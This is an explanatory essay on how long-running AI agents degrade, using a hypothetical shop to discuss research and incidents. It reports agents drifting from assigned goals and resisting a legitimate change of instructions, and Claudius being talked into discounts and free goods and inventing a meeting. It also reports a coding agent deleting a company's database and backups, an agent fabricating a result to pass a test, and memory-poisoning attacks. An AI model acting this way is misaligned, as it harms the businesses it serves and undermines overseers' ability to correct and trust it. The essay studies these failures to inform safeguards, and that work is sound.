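A more promising method is to store the rules separately from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's rules and add them to the context after each summary. This preserved over 90% of the rules, and a model then chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice questions. The firm could similarly keep a short file of rules that the agent reads every morning.

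### Imitation, and means that become ends

A long context also contains a record of the agent's past actions, and language models tend to continue patterns in the text they read. By May, the firm's agent has its instruction in context once, along with perhaps 400 examples of its own refunds, and each new refund adds another.

The same process can lead an agent to treat a means as an end. Suppose a backlog of complaints builds up in April, and the owner asks the agent to close the complaints as fast as possible. Closing them is supposed to make customers happy. Once the backlog is cleared, the agent should return to giving advice, but its recent history is almost entirely closing complaints.

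Arike and colleagues tested this with simulated share trading. Each agent managed a portfolio for a fictitious company and had a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The simulation also offered shares that served a competing goal, such as profit. The agent traded once per simulated quarter. The researchers measured drift by comparing its purchases with those in a baseline run, where it had the same goal and nothing pulled it away:

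drift through action = *b* − *e*

Here *b* is the share of the available budget that went into suitable stocks in the baseline run, and *e* is the share in the test. If *b* is 80% and *e* is 60%, the drift is 0.2. The score cannot fall below zero.

In the first test, the agents traded for 30 quarters while receiving emails from dissatisfied investors and news about successful competitors. None of these messages told them to change their goal. All four models drifted when their instruction was plainly worded. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic instruction to pursue only their goal and ignore the other removed nearly all the drift.

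In the second test, the agents had to switch goals. The emphatic instruction was to reduce emissions in the long run but to make money first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agents then had to notice that it had, invest in low-emission companies and sell the others. The money-making phase lasted up to 64 quarters, so the longest contexts exceeded 100,000 tokens.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a money-making phase of only 16 quarters, even without pressure from investors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, and in the hardest conditions it only kept slightly too many of the old shares. Across the models, failing to sell was a bigger problem than buying the wrong shares. In the firm, this kind of drift would be easy to miss, because the agent would only have to leave a fast-refund rule in place after the backlog has gone.

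Arike and colleagues then tested whether imitation caused the drift. They replaced everything the agent had written during the money-making phase with random strings. Agents drifted more as the number of random strings increased, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be affected most. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings also can't use its trading tools, so the test scores it as drifting even if nothing has replaced its goal. A test with meaningful examples of the wrong behaviour would be more convincing.

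They came closer to such a test by swapping histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude drifted more when it continued one by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, and Claude still did much better than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

### Inheriting another agent's history

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and made the swapped histories a central part of it. They tested five newer models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning before each answer, which gives seven versions. They measured drift from what the agent held at a given moment:

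drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*)/*T*

Here *S* is the amount in suitable stocks, *M* the amount in unsuitable ones and *T* the total budget. An agent with 30% in suitable stocks and 70% in unsuitable ones has a drift of 0.7. Unlike the earlier score, which covers purchases over the whole test, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

Under 30 quarters of pressure, all seven newer versions stayed at zero drift apart from small fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted again. The researchers then gave the newer versions a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them trade for another ten quarters.

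| Test | Newer versions that consistently followed the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure, own history | All seven |
| Takeover after 30 quarters of pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Takeover after a switch from a 16-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Takeover after a switch from a 32-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning usually increased the drift they had inherited from GPT-4o mini under pressure. After the 32-quarter temporary goal, most models recognized the correct goal and spent new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the old shares. This makes it less clear whether the failure was drift or lost capability. Menon and colleagues call it drift because the instruction explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget and the same models had recovered fully in other settings.

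Some of the apparent drift came from ambiguous wording. GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently only when the instruction made clear that the budget included shares the fund already held. The clearer wording made little difference for most other models.

The firm might replace its agent's model with a better one in June and pass on the full correspondence so that the new agent knows the customers. The two studies together suggest that the better model might never have started giving quick refunds if it had been used since March, but may continue them after reading about 400 of them. Testing the new model without the correspondence before the switch would not reveal this.

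A safer handover would give the new agent the original instruction, the current stock, the open orders and the firm's promises to customers, but not the record of how the old agent behaved. An ordinary summary makes this difficult because it tends to keep what the agent was doing and drop the rules. The firm would still need to keep that record available for specific questions, such as why a customer received special terms.

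The evidence for inherited drift is still narrow. The takeover test under pressure used a single history by GPT-4o mini, repeated with ten random variations. None of the models is more recent than 2025. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

A simple test of obedience didn't predict which models would drift. When a user message directly contradicted the original instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the instruction every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, yet it had readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user, but its reasoning version resisted inherited drift better than Qwen did.

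An agent's history can also make it resist a legitimate change to its instructions. In another test, models pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the original instruction to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, whereas the GPT and Gemini models adopted it immediately. If the firm's owner rewrites the refund policy in June, an agent with this tendency may keep following the old one. Menon and colleagues add that an agent that never drifts could be dangerous too, because people might be unable to correct it.

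### One concession at a time

Customers can move an agent away from its goal of making a profit by asking for discounts. If the firm earns €18 on a €60 order, a 10% discount takes a third of the profit, even though it looks like a small favour. Customers never ask to pay more, so their requests all push prices down.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office's chat platform. It kept notes on things such as the shop's balance because the full history would not fit in its context.

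Employees persuaded Claudius, the agent running the shop, to issue many discount codes, and other customers used those discounts to negotiate their own prices down. Claudius also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since nearly all customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again, Anthropic reports. The shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost.

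Each discount Claudius gave could pass as good service, and one discount became a reason to give the next. But Anthropic doesn't report that Claudius became more generous over time. It suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree from the start, and that Claudius lacked the business tools it needed. If that's right, the losses accumulated while the agent's tendencies stayed the same, so they are weak evidence that its goal changed.

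Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive over the first, Claudius. Cash set targets and had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. Cash also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds and credits had partly replaced the discounts and giveaways, and Cash had the same weakness as Claudius because it ran on the same model.

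Weeks with losses became rare, however. Anthropic attributes much of this to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, but employees had grown tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement doesn't show that the agent had become immune to persuasion.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters run the shop in their newsroom and try to outwit the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify this trial as goal drift in their study of recorded incidents. They report that the agent gradually moved away from its profit goal over three weeks, as customers persuaded it to cut prices, give away stock and buy a live fish, until the business went broke.

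The newspaper's own account suggests a faster collapse, in which the agent gave away nearly all its stock "within days" (quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*). According to FlowingData (2025), one journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a clearly fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging. All prices dropped to zero. The journalist Joanna Stern writes that colleagues teased the agent and tried together to outsmart it.

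The trial therefore combined small concessions with at least one large deception that a check on price changes could have stopped. It shows that determined people can persuade an agent to abandon its goal, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly ordinary customers would do so, because they would like refunds but mostly have no interest in bankrupting the firm.

Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a later Andon Labs project, Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna decides what to sell and at what price. The surplus of candles resembles the espresso firm's surplus of gaskets, but it could equally come from a poor forecast, with no change in the agent's goal. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said its AI does very well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once,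 which sounds more like limited capability than goal drift. He also said AI was ready to run vending machines, but that judgment deserves some caution because his company builds such businesses.

### Memories that reshape later choices

A new session with an empty context removes the old examples and conversations, but not what the agent has stored. Suppose that in March a customer with a leaking machine calms down after a refund, and the agent saves a note about it. In April, while tidying its notes, the agent turns this one into a general procedure of giving a refund before asking questions. In May it follows the procedure with a customer who only asked how to fit a gasket. The agent records this as another success because the customer thanks it for the money.

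Ding and colleagues describe weaknesses that can lead an agent away from its original goal. An agent can learn a procedure from one success and repeat it where it no longer fits. A summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks the summary higher. When an agent condenses its notes, it can delete a detail that a later decision needs, such as the leak in the March case. A learned procedure can also silently overwrite a stored fact.

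These descriptions explain how memory can fail but don't show how often it does. Recorded incidents offer some support for them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified 56 of their 695 cases as accumulated behavioural drift. In 43 of these, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and most often the system had changed because of what it retained from earlier exchanges. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay adapted to its users and became racist and abusive within sixteen hours of its release. Only 13 of the 56 involved agents that mostly acted on their own, and public incident records can't show how common such drift is among ordinary users.

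An agent's notes can contain events that never happened. During the first phase of the shop experiment, Claudius claimed for about a day to be a human who would deliver products in person. It then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that the episode was an April Fool's joke. The agent repeated this explanation to employees and went back to normal work. The false memory seems to have helped in this case, but a false note about a supplier's prices would not help.

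Memory can also protect a goal, as the separate list of rules did in the experiment with summaries. Whether it does depends largely on who can change an entry and how much authority the entry has. Ding and colleagues suggest checking where each stored item came from, whether anyone can revise it, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference, a policy or a skill. The firm's owner could lock the instruction of 1 March and let the agent store its own experiences only as evidence. The agent could then remember that one customer with a leaking machine was happy with a refund, but it could not make "refund first" a rule without asking the owner.

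## How do hidden defects build up, and what sets them off?

A "refund first" rule in an agent's notes affects the next customer who writes in. Other things an agent leaves behind have no effect for months. For example, the espresso-parts firm's pricing script from April treats every amount as euros. This fault is a latent defect, which does no damage until a later condition, called the trigger, activates it. Here the trigger is the first order in Swiss francs.

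James Reason developed the idea in *Human Error* (1990), using accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. He distinguished operators' mistakes, which usually have effects within minutes, from weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures had built in long before. He later called these weaknesses latent conditions and compared them to germs that a body carries without falling ill. An accident happens when several latent conditions combine with a mistake or an unusual event. Reason thought it more useful to look for latent conditions than to guess an operator's next mistake, because people can find the conditions before an accident happens.

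A long-running agent acts as a designer when it writes a script or procedure, and as an operator when it runs something that others built. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups on the same storage volume, in about nine seconds. Someone had created the latent condition by issuing an access token that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed the deletion of live data, and the agent triggered it by using that token.

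### Where agents leave defects

The firm's agent could leave a latent defect in almost anything that outlasts a task:

| Place | Defect | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The pricing script treats every amount as euros | A rare input: an order in Swiss francs |
| Configuration | The customer database answers anyone who asks, logged in or not | An attacker who asks |
| Data records | The weight of a boiler is in grams instead of kilograms | An update to the courier's software, which starts to charge by recorded weight |
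| Memory | A note tells the agent to check wholesale discounts with a particular colleague | The colleague leaves |
| Scheduled jobs | A nightly job copies every order ever placed, so it takes longer each week | Load: in December it is still running when customers arrive |
| Documentation | A guide says that the shop's web address renews automatically | The date on which it expires |

The work in every row looks finished until the trigger occurs. The guide may be the most dangerous example, because people stop checking something once they read that somebody else has taken care of it.

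A defect can also begin with a task that the agent appears to have completed. Rahman and colleagues show a run in which an agent made up a result instead of computing it and still passed the test. In a benchmark the invented number has no further effect, but in a company somebody might later use it to make a decision. Deleting data can leave a defect too. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record may survive in material derived from it, so a customer who asked a firm to erase her address could still receive its catalogue. They also warn that an attacker can plant an instruction in an agent's memory during an ordinary conversation, and that the instruction may take effect long after the conversation has ended.

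Having a person present does not reliably prevent errors from going unnoticed. In 152 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 114 of those 152, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department for A$440,000. The report contained invented academic references, which an academic outside the firm discovered after publication. Public incident records do not include errors that nobody has noticed yet.

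### Twenty defects after 100 days

Latent defects behave like water in a bath. New ones flow in with each change, and they leave when somebody finds them or a trigger reveals them. Suppose an agent makes 50 changes a day, one change in 100 contains a defect, and review catches 60% of the defects. The number that get through each day is

50 × 1/100 × 0.4 = 0.2

or one every five days. After 100 days, 20 have got through. If each is triggered once in 500 days on average, the firm can expect 20/500 = 0.04 failures a day, which is one every 25 days.

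A few defects will already have caused a failure by then, and the firm will have repaired them. If it always repairs a defect after the first failure, the number present after *t* days is on average

100 × (1 − e^(−*t*/500))

This gives 18 defects after 100 days instead of 20. The firm sees about two failures in the first 100 days, five in the next 100 and eight in the 100 after that, although the agent's work has not gotten worse. The number of defects levels off near 100, when failures remove them as fast as new ones arrive, at a rate of one every five days.

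When something fails, people usually look at what changed recently. On day 100 of this example, only 8% of the defects present are less than a week old, and half are more than 47 days old. Someone who searches only the past week's changes will miss the cause in about 92% of cases.

Failures also continue after the agent stops. If the owner switches it off on day 100, the 18 defects remain and cause about nine failures over the following year. Comparing failures before and after the switch-off would make the agent look harmless, because more failures would happen afterward.

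Review has a large effect because it limits how many new defects get in. If the reviewer tires and catches 20% of them instead of 60%, defects accumulate twice as fast. Searching for old defects helps even more. If a weekly search finds a fifth of those present, the number stays between about five and seven for as long as the agent works, and a failure occurs roughly every 80 days. This assumes that the search can recognise every kind of defect, since any kind it always misses will accumulate as before.

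All these figures are invented, and the least realistic assumption is that every defect has the same chance of being triggered. A fault on the payment page shows up within hours, while a fault in the handling of 29 February can stay hidden for four years. Tests and early failures remove the defects with common triggers, so most of those left have rare triggers. The same number of defects will therefore cause fewer failures than in the model, and a month with few failures will be weaker evidence that few defects remain.

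The model also uses a fixed defect rate of one change in 100, however long the agent has been working. That rate could rise if the agent has to build on its own untidy code.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened to open-source software after its developers began using Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI agent. Cursor lets developers save instructions for the agent in a file with a recognisable name. The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for these files and took the date of a project's first one as the date it adopted Cursor. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and selected 1,380 that had not but had a similar history of activity.

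They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how the adopters changed with how the other projects changed over the same months. The difference between those changes is the estimated effect of Cursor. This removes the influence of anything that affected all projects alike, such as a general slowdown in open-source work, provided both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. Nobody can prove that condition, but the two groups followed similar trends before adoption.

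| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | No significant change |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
| Complexity of the code | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | No significant change |

The gain in speed was brief. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the advantage was gone after two months. The additional warnings and complexity persisted. (The discussion in the paper puts the rise in complexity at 25%, but the main estimate is 42%.)

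Most of the extra warnings appeared because the projects had more code. Once He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. This suggests that code written with Cursor drew about as many warnings per line as other code but was somewhat harder to understand. The total still matters for the number of defects in a project, because a firm with 30% more warnings has that many more to examine even if the increase comes from having more code.

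Complexity and warnings also seemed to slow the projects down later. He and colleagues describe a cycle in which fast work leaves problems that slow later work. But their own model suggests that complexity would have had to rise far more than it did to cancel the gain in speed. They think many developers probably tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less.

Developers who adopt Cursor may also be about to expand their project, which could explain the results, and matching on past activity can't rule that out. However, the effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's instructions also made at least 80% of the commits, which counts against this explanation. Nearly half of the adopters showed signs of using other AI tools, and some of the comparison projects probably used them too, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time,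 not with work done without AI. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, and large companies may review code more strictly. The observations end in August 2025, and models and tools have changed a great deal since.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without any human programmer involved. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and must extend the program it wrote before. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for two more programming languages, more flexible search patterns, automatic corrections and finally support for another three languages. An agent that has written Python's peculiarities into every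 part of the tool must then rewrite much of it or add special cases.

The agent keeps its files between checkpoints but not its earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. The firm's agent is in much the same position when it returns in May to change a script it wrote in March, unless it saved its reasons for writing the script that way.

Orlanski and colleagues measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded, and what they call structural erosion. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in a few overloaded functions, a function being a named block of code that does one job. They gave each function a weight:

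weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the combined weight of all functions with more than ten paths, divided by the combined weight of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 20 × √100 = 200, and ten functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each, which weigh 3 × √16 = 12 apiece. Its erosion is 200/320, or about 63%.

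Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of overloaded functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. It wrote seven nearly identical pieces of code to handle seven options, instead of one piece that all seven could share.

Copies like these can easily contain a latent defect. Suppose the firm's agent has written the sales tax rule into seven parts of the web shop. When the tax rate changes, it updates only six of them. The seventh, which handles returns from abroad, keeps the old rate, but this causes no error until a customer in another country returns a pump.

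For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks:

| | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per measurement | 0.026 | 0.005 |

Human code also decays, but more slowly. The last row needs some caution, because each agent checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while the measurements of a GitHub project can be taken far apart in the history of a large, established codebase.

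When researchers told three OpenAI models which bad habits to avoid, erosion fell by 34% to 58%. GPT-5.5 then averaged 0.21 for both erosion and verbosity, which made its code less eroded than the average GitHub project and only slightly more verbose. In most cases, the code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate as without the instruction, but GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish. The models also cost more to run, and the share of checkpoints at which they passed all the tests fell by 2.4 percentage points on average.

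Duplication nearly doubled over the course of the benchmark but did not rise significantly in the projects that adopted Cursor. Human developers on those projects may have removed or rejected copies. The code checker that He and colleagues used also counts only fairly long duplicates, so it would miss many short ones.

### From untidy code to defects

Neither study counted latent defects. A code checker's warning may be a false alarm, and an overloaded function can work correctly for years. Such code makes a mistake more likely at the next change, but it doesn't necessarily contain one already.

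In SlopCodeBench, the pass rate on tests of detailed functionality fell from 62.7% to 57.7% between the start and the end of the problems, while the rate on tests of error handling fell from 80.1% to 62.2%. Error-handling code runs when a file is missing or an input makes no sense, so in everyday use it may not run for months. If agents neglect this code most as a program grows, faults will build up where ordinary use is least likely to reveal them. Part of the fall occurred because an agent that crashed midway scored zero on everything that remained, but that should have lowered both rates and can't easily explain why error handling fell so much more.

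Every model failed at least one test on each of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. A test from an early checkpoint counts again at each later one, so a single early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Orlanski and colleagues cite another benchmark, by Deng and colleagues, in which agents built on their own code across 98 milestones and the pass rate fell from 80% to 38%.

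The most direct evidence would come from following individual changes after people accept them into a project. Researchers would have to record whether a person or an agent wrote each change, wait a year or two, and trace every later repair back to the change that made it necessary. Watanabe and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, studied 567 changes that Claude Code had proposed to open-source projects, which accepted 83.8% of them. Acceptance shows that the maintainers were satisfied at the time, as the firm's owner was with the pricing script in April, but it doesn't show whether those changes needed more repairs than human ones a year later.

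### Lovable

Lovable builds web applications from descriptions in ordinary language, so its users don't need to know how to program. According to Wang and colleagues, its agent wrote an access check with inverted logic, more than 170 applications shipped with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Their account appears to merge two separate discoveries.

A scan in March 2025 found the 170 applications. Matt Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes how he found that a small change to a request on a site built with Lovable returned the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable.

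Applications built with Lovable often run mostly in the visitor's browser and fetch their data directly from a database service called Supabase. The key they use is public by design, so protection depends on row-level security, which is rules in the database that determine which rows each visitor may read or change. If those rules are missing, anyone can retrieve all the data.

Palmer and a colleague wrote a program that opened the home pages of 1,645 applications from Lovable's showcase, recorded each request for data, and repeated it asking for every row. Inadequate access rules exposed data in 170 of the applications (10.3%), including phone numbers, payment details and the passwords that programs use to access one another. The program checked only home pages, without logging in, so it probably missed some cases.

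The inverted check was discovered about a year later, in a single application. The entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable had showcased. The Daily Perspective's *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026) reports 18,697 exposed records, including those of students at American universities. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, the check blocked logged-in users and let everyone else read all the user data, delete accounts and change credit balances. Khan mentioned the earlier scan of 1,645 applications in his own account, which may be why the two cases have been conflated.

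The 170 applications with missing database rules are a better example of latent harm than the inverted check, although the inverted check is more striking. Anyone who read the inverted check would see a line that is plainly wrong. It should also have turned away legitimate users, so a test with one ordinary account might have exposed it. When the database rules are missing, there is no wrong line to read, and the application works for everybody who uses it as intended. Only a visitor who edits a request triggers the defect.

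The defect also persisted after people knew about it. Palmer wrote to Lovable on 21 March. On 14 April, an engineer at another company independently found the same weakness and published it. Ten days later Lovable introduced a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only whether an application had any rules, not whether they were correct. When he returned to the original site in late May, some protection was in place, but he could get around it by removing one line from his request. He then added a record that marked him as a paying customer.

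A scan that checks only whether rules exist may make matters worse, because a user who sees a passed check has less reason to look further. By the time of Khan's discovery, Lovable offered a free scan before publication but let users decide whether to act on the results.

### Human programmers leave defects too

People wrote software full of latent defects long before agents existed, so the number of defects in agents' work means little without a comparison to people's work. The available comparisons are less unfavorable to agents than the Lovable case suggests. In the projects that adopted Cursor, warnings grew in proportion to the code. With a careful instruction, GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average GitHub project. He and colleagues also report mixed results from controlled experiments on whether developers write more or less secure code with the help of a language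 model. This evidence does not establish that an agent's change is more likely to be defective than a person's.

An agent can leave more defects than a programmer even if its changes are equally good, because it makes more of them. Suppose a programmer makes 10 changes a day, one in 100 is defective, and review catches 60% of the defects. After 100 days, 4 defects have got through. An agent with half the defect rate that makes 50 changes a day leaves 10. To match the programmer's total, it would need a defect rate of one in 500. This calculation uses the same 60% catch rate for both, but people who review an agent's work tend to become less careful as requests pile up.

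It may be unfair to blame the agent for defects that come from doing more work. Fifty changes might give the firm five times as many useful features, and a programmer who built that many would also have left more defects. Many of Lovable's users couldn't have built their applications without it. But the people whose phone numbers leaked didn't share in these benefits, which did nothing to make their data safer.

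Agents also repeat the same mistakes across projects. When one service produces the same weakness in 170 applications, an attacker can find them all with one program. The attacker would have to study each application separately if 170 programmers had each made their own mistake. Palmer finished his scan the day after he discovered the first case. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the weakness's entry in a Spanish public database, rates it 9.3 out of 10, which is critical.

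A shared default can have the same effect without any faulty code. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Replit and two similar services. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Some of the services made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Many of the other items were presumably meant to be public, so the 380,000 total doesn't measure harm.

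Sameness also has an advantage, because a service can protect every application it later builds by changing one default. No one could do that for 170 independent programmers. Existing applications still need separate repairs, and their owners may have forgotten about them.

It can also be unclear who should repair a defect. Lovable disputes the entry in the vulnerability database, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* notes that this position drew criticism. Palmer suspected that many users didn't understand row-level security, and people can hardly take responsibility for a rule they have never heard of. Reason's distinction is useful here because the service's defaults existed before any customer made a mistake, and the service was much better placed to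 find the problem.

If a programmer had written the firm's pricing script, the owner could phone her when the first Swiss order went wrong, and she might remember assuming that every customer would pay in euros. Programmers eventually leave or forget too, but the agent's conversation from April may already be gone by May. A new session can read the script and explain what it does, but it can only guess whether somebody decided to ignore other currencies or nobody thought of them. If the agent had written "assumes all prices are in euros" at the top of the file, the next person or agent to add a country to the shop might have noticed the problem.

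## How do agents, people and markets amplify one another?

The espresso-parts firm's pricing script does the same thing every night, whatever anyone else does, but the agent's gasket orders and the supplier's prices push each other up. The orders and prices form a feedback loop, a cycle in which an agent's output changes its surroundings and the change comes back as input.

### How much of the effect returns

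A simple formula describes such a loop:

*x*(next) = *g* × *x* + *u*

Here *x* is the size of the effect in the current cycle, such as the number of boxes of gaskets the agent orders in a week beyond what the firm needs. The constant *u* is a small outside push, such as one extra box a week because customers complain about missing parts. The factor *g* is the share of one cycle's effect that returns in the next. If *g* is 0.5, an excess of 4 boxes this week adds 2 boxes to next week's excess, on top of the one from new complaints.

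As long as *g* is below 1, the effect settles at *u*/(1 − *g*). For *u* = 1, that is 2 boxes when *g* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *g* is 1 or more, the effect grows without limit.

| *g* | After 5 weeks | After 20 weeks | After 100 weeks | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | No limit |
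| 1.02 | 5.2 | 24.3 | 312.2 | No limit |

When *g* is closer to 1, the excess grows larger but takes longer to reach its final size, so it is hard to predict that size from the first few weeks. After five weeks, the excess is 4.1 boxes at *g* = 0.9 and 4.9 at *g* = 0.99, a difference that ordinary variation in sales would hide. But the final excess is ten times larger at *g* = 0.99. The excess reaches 90% of its final size in 22 weeks at *g* = 0.9 and in 230 weeks, or more than four years, at *g* = 0.99.

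The excess also takes longer to fade when *g* is higher. If customers stop complaining, it halves in one week at *g* = 0.5 but in 69 weeks at *g* = 0.99. Halving the push only halves the final excess, while lowering *g* from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts it by 90%.

In practice, *g* often combines the reactions of several parties. Suppose each extra box raises the supplier's price by 8 cents, and each cent leads the agent to order another 0.12 boxes. Then *g* is 8 × 0.12 = 0.96, and the excess settles at 25 times the push. Neither reaction looks alarming on its own, and the firm and the supplier each know only their own. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn the Australian government about this kind of failure, which emerges between agents and which no single organisation's controls can reach.

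Here the firm could break the loop alone by basing its orders on its own sales and ignoring the supplier's price. Real loops are less regular than the formula, because *g* changes when a warehouse fills up or money runs out.

### Programs that learn to charge high prices

Researchers have measured feedback between automated systems most thoroughly in pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. The basic version had two sellers with similar products and 15 possible prices.

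The programs used Q-learning. Each kept a table of the long-run profit expected from every price, given what both sellers had charged in the previous period. It usually chose the price with the highest expected profit but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on. After each sale, it corrected the entry it had used. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

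Calvano and colleagues measured the result on a scale between competition and monopoly:

profit gain = (*π* − *π*ᴺ)/(*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

Here *π* is the average profit per seller, *π*ᴺ is the profit when each seller does the best it can in a single round of competition, and *π*ᴹ is the profit if both act as one monopolist. A gain of 0 means ordinary competition and a gain of 1 means full monopoly profit. Across the settings tested, the programs reached gains of 0.7 to 0.9.

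The high prices lasted because when one program cut its price, the other did too. Both then returned to the old level only gradually, which made a price cut unprofitable. When the programs gave little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. It was also small when they had no memory of earlier prices and so could not respond to a cut.

Learning took about 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the tested range, or eight years at five minutes per period, although profits began to rise much earlier. Companies could train such programs in simulation first, but the skill transferred badly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

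### German petrol stations

Software that automatically sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Germany collects the prices of all its petrol stations, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) could study what happened next.

The economists did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or quicker reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such changes came close together. Most of these changes occurred in mid-2017. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of its brand had adopted, because a head office's decision should not depend on conditions at any one station.

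The 2020 working paper estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by 9%. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. Clark and Ershov, from the same team, gave higher figures in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), with margins rising roughly 15% overall and almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted.

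In the working paper, stations with no competitor nearby showed no significant change in margins. If the software raised margins only by forecasting demand better, those stations should have benefited just as much as the others. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, though it doesn't show that anyone intended it. The economists know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

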